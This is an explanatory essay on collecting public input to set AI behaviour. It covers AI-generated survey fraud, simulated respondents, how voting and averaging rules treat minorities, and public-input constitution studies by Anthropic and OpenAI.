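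The risk also depends on how people get into the survey. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire that researchers shared openly online in 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The same could happen to a hospital that posted a link to its kidney questionnaire. The risk is lower if the pollster picks people from a register and invites them by name, and *Public opinion trends in American society* reports that it almost disappears in face-to-face interviews.

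Checking identities would help keep false answers out of online surveys, but it could make the sample less representative, because an undocumented immigrant, for example, may not want to show a passport before answering questions about a hospital. False answers can come from people as well as bots. A researcher quoted in Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for the money.

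### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use AI answers on purpose. They tell a language model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old woman from Argentina with a university degree, and repeat this for hundreds of invented people. This is very cheap, and Wu and colleagues polled 4,000 simulated residents about a data centre for $36.20.

*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared six models with real answers to 15 World Values Survey questions about the economy and people's living conditions in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. In 94.4% of the 90 comparisons, a model's average differed from the human average by more than chance would explain. With so many answers, even a small difference can pass that test, so a second comparison is more informative. It drew real people at random from the survey and checked whether their average or the model's was closer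 to the true one. A model was about as accurate as one randomly chosen person, who was closer 47.5% of the time. The average of two people was closer 60.8% of the time, and that of 16 people more than 86%.

Some of the questions were about whether a household had gone without food or medicine. There is no good way for a model to determine that, and it may do better on topics people often write about.

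Lin and colleagues ran a broader test. In one task, a model read a description of a real person and predicted whether that person's attitude to a subject was positive, neutral or negative. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o was right 38% of the time, or 43% after seeing some examples. Smaller models the researchers trained on real interviews and surveys reached 55 to 57%. General-purpose models did worst for groups under-represented in their training data. National polls often reach these groups badly too, so simulation is least helpful for filling the gaps in a poll.

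A model might match people's opinions better if it had a fuller description of them. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports earlier research in which telling a model to answer as a member of an American group brought its opinions only modestly closer to that group's. The paper argues that age, sex and education aren't enough, and adds people's attitudes and moral views to the description. But a pollster who already knows a community's moral views has less reason to simulate a poll about them.

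The choice of model can also change the result. Wu and colleagues simulated residents to match census figures for Taylor County in Texas, and used three models to generate their answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5, 40% of the residents distrusted the government's ability to regulate the data centre. The share was 32% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost zero with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The Qwen-Max residents were also far more optimistic about the economy. The sample matched the county in every case, so weighting could not have corrected the difference. Wu and colleagues say that simulated answers may not be a substitute for those of real people, and present the method as a way to spot likely concerns early.

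Asking simulated people what values an AI should have is circular. Suppose a company has its model play 1,000 citizens and asks them how a chatbot should behave. The answers will depend partly on how the company trained the model, including its earlier decisions about how a chatbot should behave. If the company then trains its next model on these answers, it will have confirmed its own choices without giving any citizen a chance to object. The Economist's comparison in 2026 suggests that people in Latin America and Africa would lose most from this, since none of the 25 models it tested had values like theirs.

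The problem is smaller when a model works with what real people have said. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) had a model read social media posts from before the 2020 presidential election and record each writer's likely characteristics and vote. They then matched the writers to population figures, much as a pollster weights a sample. Human readers tended to agree with the model's judgments about the writers. The method still has the problem of self-selection, because the posts came from people who chose to write about politics online.

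Researchers could also check simulated answers against a small real poll. Wu and colleagues describe a way to do this but lacked the money to try it. They would measure the model's errors on questions that real residents had answered, then use those errors to calculate a margin of error for its answers to new questions. The margin would be valid only if the model's errors on the new questions were similar to those on the old ones. A model might predict residents' views on higher water bills quite well but be badly wrong about their views on whether a former drinker should get a kidney.

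## How answers become instructions for an AI system

Even with a thousand stable answers from the right people, a developer must still combine them into one result and translate that result into a form the AI system can use. Participants rarely see either step, though both can change what the system does.

### Majorities, averages and agreement across groups

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people to vote on rules for its chatbot. They fall into two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200, and the members of each group tend to vote alike. One proposed rule would let the chatbot joke about any religion, and another would require it to admit when it is unsure.

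| Proposed rule | Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Support overall | Product of the two groups' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about any religion | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Admit when unsure | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

If the company ranks the rules by total votes, the rule about jokes comes first, with 760 votes to 700. If it multiplies the support in one group by the support in the other, the rule about admitting uncertainty comes first, because low support in either group lowers the product.

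Multiplying the groups' levels of support gives the group of 200 as much influence on the score as the group of 800. That seems reasonable if the 200 belong to a religion that the chatbot would otherwise mock, but less so if they want it to present a conspiracy theory as fact. The method also helps the smaller group block rules, but not pass ones that matter only to its own members. A rule supported by 90% of the 200 and only 20% of the 800 also scores 0.18. Adding more groups lowers the score too, so 70% support in each of five groups would give only 0.17.

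Majority rule has a different problem when there are more than two options. Take the AI agent that finds a cheaper flight on the wrong day. It could ask the user, buy the ticket or ignore the offer. Suppose that three equally large groups rank these options as follows:

- ask, buy, ignore
- buy, ignore, ask
- ignore, ask, buy

Two-thirds of people prefer asking to buying, two-thirds prefer buying to ignoring, and two-thirds prefer ignoring to asking. Whatever the company chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If it holds the votes one after another, the result depends on the order. If the first vote is between asking and buying, asking wins and then loses to ignoring in the second.

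Averaging avoids such cycles because every option gets a single number, but it gives more influence to people with extreme ratings. If six people rate option A 60 and option B 50, and four people rate A 0 and B 100, B wins with an average of 70 to A's 36, although most people preferred A.

### Letting models of voters decide

There is no time to poll people in the moment before a self-driving car crashes, so *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed that statistical models of voters should vote instead. The researchers used about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made in the Moral Machine game. For each player, a program estimated weights for 23 features of a scene, such as the number of children or dogs.

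Running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers averaged their weights beforehand. The car would score its options with the average weights and choose the highest-scoring one. It would do this only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

To test the shortcut, the researchers compared the averaged model's choices with an estimate of how the individual models would have voted. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information about the models, but this test doesn't show whether the models describe the players well. Players made about 14 choices each, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, models trained on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time.

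Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite later work that reduced it by assuming all the players' weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's choices help to estimate each player's model. They also describe a later project with a Pittsburgh food charity, in which many participants made up to 100 choices and the models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. Those participants were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the subject well.

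The researchers also proved that the common voting rules would all select the same option once the voters had been averaged into a single model of this kind. By then the averaging has already settled the disagreements between voters, so the decision to average matters more than the choice of voting rule.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how that decision affects a minority. To illustrate their argument with the hospital, suppose that 800 of 1,000 residents care only about how much a patient would benefit from a kidney, and 200 care only about how long the patient has waited. The average weights are then 0.8 for benefit and 0.2 for waiting.

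The two groups disagree only when one patient would benefit more and the other has waited longer. With the average weights, the patient who has waited longer gets the kidney only if his lead in waiting is more than four times the other patient's lead in benefit. If differences between the options are spread evenly in all directions, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the 200 get the outcome they prefer in about 16% of disputes, although they are 20% of the residents.

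The shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. If the 200 also counted benefit against a patient, with weights of −0.87 for benefit and 0.5 for waiting, they would win only about 6% of disputes. Groups are unlikely to oppose each other this directly over kidneys, but it is easier to imagine in politics.

The majority can do better still by misreporting its views. The 800 could pretend to hold a long wait slightly against a patient and report a weight of −0.25 for waiting. The average weight for waiting would then be

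0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0,

and the minority's answers would have no effect. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do something like this, whatever the minority reports. If both groups answer strategically and reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes no such point exists, because the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed.

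These results assume, for simplicity, that everyone within a group has the same views and that people report their weights directly. A Moral Machine player who clicked on pictures could hardly have planned such a manoeuvre, but an organised campaign might try it if a company announced its method in advance. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the voting system to other ways of comparing options, also warns that people should not be able to gain by lying or by voting several times.

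Averaging also looks better beside some of the alternatives. In the hospital example, the 200 would win the following shares of disputes:

| Method | Disputes the 200 would win |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of patients | 0% |
| Average weights, honest answers | about 16% |
| Average weights, strategic answers | 0% |
| Median weights | 0% |
| The answers of one resident, drawn at random each time | 20% |

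The random draw gives the minority its proportionate share, and nobody gains by lying, because a resident's false answers would count against him if he were drawn. Feffer and colleagues note the objection that the draw leaves too much to chance. A hospital would have trouble telling a patient that she missed a kidney because the resident drawn that day did not care about waiting time. They conclude that a better formula can't reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people also need ways to discuss those values.

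### A constitution written with the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the multiplying rule in an experiment that began in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they collected principles from the public and trained a language model on them.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. The researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends. Participants used a version of Polis, a website for wiki surveys, and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers began with 21 examples to show participants what kind of statement they wanted, seven of them inspired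 by Anthropic's existing principles.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no means of reporting anything. The results therefore omit the public's view of a real moral question because of a technical limit at the time. An AI agent with access to email could now report illegal activity.

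The software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers multiplied each statement's estimated support in one group by its support in the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. This put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass (0.85² ≈ 0.72), so the rule about admitting uncertainty in the earlier example would have failed.

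A high cutoff produces a list that few people object to, but it leaves out most of what people disagree about. Anthropic quotes two opposed statements from participants about whether the common good should come before individual rights and liberty. A rule that favors agreement across groups will tend to drop both, but the chatbot still has to respond when a user asks whether vaccination should be compulsory.

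The researchers next merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not get extra weight because several people had submitted it. Three of them did this separately and settled their differences by discussion. They then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but acknowledge that each of these steps could have moved the list away from what participants meant.

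About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, on presenting all sides and on access for people with disabilities. Its principles also described behaviour to encourage, rather than behaviour to avoid, more often than Anthropic's did. The researchers did not ask participants which principle should take priority when two conflict, and left that to the model.

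### What the public's principles changed

In constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic developed, a model judges which of two replies better fits a principle from a written constitution. Developers then train the chatbot on these judgments, much as they would on people's choices. Huang and colleagues trained two small models identically except for their constitutions.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
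|---|---|---|
| Questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on both ratings, although the gap in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant.

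The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also answered some factual questions that the other model avoided. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider it real.

It also resembled the public slightly less, with answers to questions from American opinion surveys that were 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. This complicates the argument that a model should share the values of the population it serves, because people may hold strong political opinions and still not want a chatbot to repeat them.

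Nobody directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. The differences between the models are consistent with the two lists, but Huang and colleagues say there is still no proper test.

The public's constitution never replaced Anthropic's in a commercial model. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported adding one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the experiment's 95 ideas. That principle is hardly controversial, so adopting it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if the public wanted something the company opposed.

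Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits contributions from Anthropic colleagues, external reviewers and several Claude models. The outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Neither source mentions consulting a sample of the public.

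The document is open to comment in a looser sense. Askell and colleagues expect to revise it, and customers can send feedback when a reply seems to depart from it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. *Claude's AI Constitution Series* (Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues) quotes Anthropic's hope that an outside community will form to critique such documents. These critics may have excellent objections, but they would be volunteers, not a sample of the public.

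### Checking OpenAI's rules against people's choices

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that began with rules the company had already written. The study compared the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States. All could read English, though they could give their reasons in their own language.

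Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, saw messages to a chatbot for which the best answer was a matter of judgment. Each message came with four possible replies. Researchers had generated three to reflect different opinions on how to answer, and the fourth came from the model GPT-4o. Each person ranked the replies to between 5 and 20 messages, explained the rankings, scored criteria for a good answer, and wrote criteria of their own.

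OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same replies according to it. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. Applying a general rule to a new case takes interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model doing this to a judge deciding a case that lawmakers did not foresee. Two judges can read the same statute differently, and OpenAI says that another model might have ranked the replies differently.

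OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 Thinking on data related to human preferences, which may partly explain why its rankings agreed with those of participants. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence that people endorse the written rules.

Researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with participants. In the second, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked them against people's stated reasons. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. However, the second method would not work with a million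 participants, because no researcher could read all their answers.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, though someone who ranked a blunt reply first in one conversation may not want bluntness as a rule. The STELA rules had the same problem.

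The study also used only preferences that participants broadly shared. OpenAI left their disagreements for later research, recognising that these may reveal cultural differences that no single default can satisfy.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the document and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It says many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate attempts to gather democratic input. It does not say how many came from each, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey mattered compared with a well-argued complaint.

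The same account distinguishes hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. A user who dislikes the chatbot's usual tone can ask for another, so it matters less whether OpenAI combined everyone's views on tone correctly. Public input would therefore matter most for the hard rules. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt public proposals the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy, and the hard rules stand highest.

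### Principles drawn from people's reasons

A program that infers rules from people's choices can mistake their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote to a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies were compared, and both asked what this meant. The person comparing them preferred the longer one, and a program might have concluded that people like detail. But the person wrote that the shorter reply seemed dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English.

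Bell and colleagues therefore had a language model turn people's written reasons into principles. A program grouped similar principles, and the model summarised each group. The researchers scored each summary by how well it predicted which replies people chose. They did much the same with the general wishes from the PRISM survey, but scored each summary by how closely the principles in its group resembled one another. The constitution consisted of five principles from each source.

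The general wishes were included because people comment mostly on faults they see. A rater who compares two polite replies has no reason to mention that a chatbot should never encourage violence. Safety-related words appeared 2.5% of the time in the raters' reasons, compared with 10.7% in PRISM.

In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred this constitution to one that an older method had derived from choices alone, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, without knowing which constitution they came from, and had little preference for either set. The clearest difference was on fairness, and it favoured the older method.

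Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. Someone may agree with every principle on a list about style and still reject the list because it omits safety. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell how much the reasons helped. People may have preferred the new constitution for its general wishes about ethics and safety, which came from PRISM and which the older method's constitution lacked. A fairer test of the reasons would leave the PRISM material out of both constitutions.

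The choice of constitution affected the models' behaviour. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 messages designed to provoke harmful replies. They classified 11% of replies from the model with the new constitution as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

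Bell and colleagues say their method produces only candidates. The people whose reasons went into the principles never saw the final wording, and a program's score can't count as their consent. Bell and colleagues want developers to discuss such a constitution with the people it affects and have them ratify it, a step OpenAI left out, before training a model on it.

### Who has the last word

In both companies' projects, staff decided what to do with the public's answers. Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts for *Going Public* (2023), a study of public participation at commercial AI laboratories. They found piecemeal efforts that gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the companies. On this view, consultation can be mostly for show, since a company can claim public support for rules it would have adopted anyway.

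*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that Anthropic's constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic. It adds that such a thorough document can seem to settle questions that the public should still be debating, such as whether AI should help choose bombing targets. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by Belshaw, says that the constitution lacks a traditional source of legitimacy because its norms are private and come from the top.

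OpenAI gives the opposite reason for publishing its rules in detail, saying that people can then criticise specific rules and tell whether a chatbot's behaviour is a mistake or a policy. Both points can be true, and much depends on how easily people can read the document. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for humans, while Askell and colleagues wrote their document mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility.

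Developers have several reasons for keeping a veto. Respondents see one conversation at a time, while a company has to consider the effects of applying the same rule to millions of people. Somebody who approves of a persuasive political message may not be thinking of a campaign that sends a different message to every voter. OpenAI mentions this risk, and for erotica it mentions children's safety and emotional dependence. It also has to consider whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends.

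Another reason is that rules may need to change quickly. Askell and colleagues expect parts of their constitution to look mistaken later, and Zvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. A rule that only a new national vote could change might stay in force long after people discovered the harm it did. About 1,000 survey participants also have no mandate to bind everyone else, even if the company had none either, and some of what they want may be unjust.

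These are good reasons to let a company refuse some proposals, but not to let it refuse them without explanation, because it may also reject a rule that would cost it money and say the reason was safety. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by publishing its data and discussing changes it had declined to make.

A company could go further by limiting its veto before it sees the answers. For example, the hospital's board could promise to adopt the town's weights unless they were illegal or the hospital's doctors showed they would cause avoidable deaths. It could publish its reason for every refusal and take the final wording back to the residents. If the residents voted to give long waits more weight and the board refused because the change would be expensive, everyone could see that it had broken its promise.
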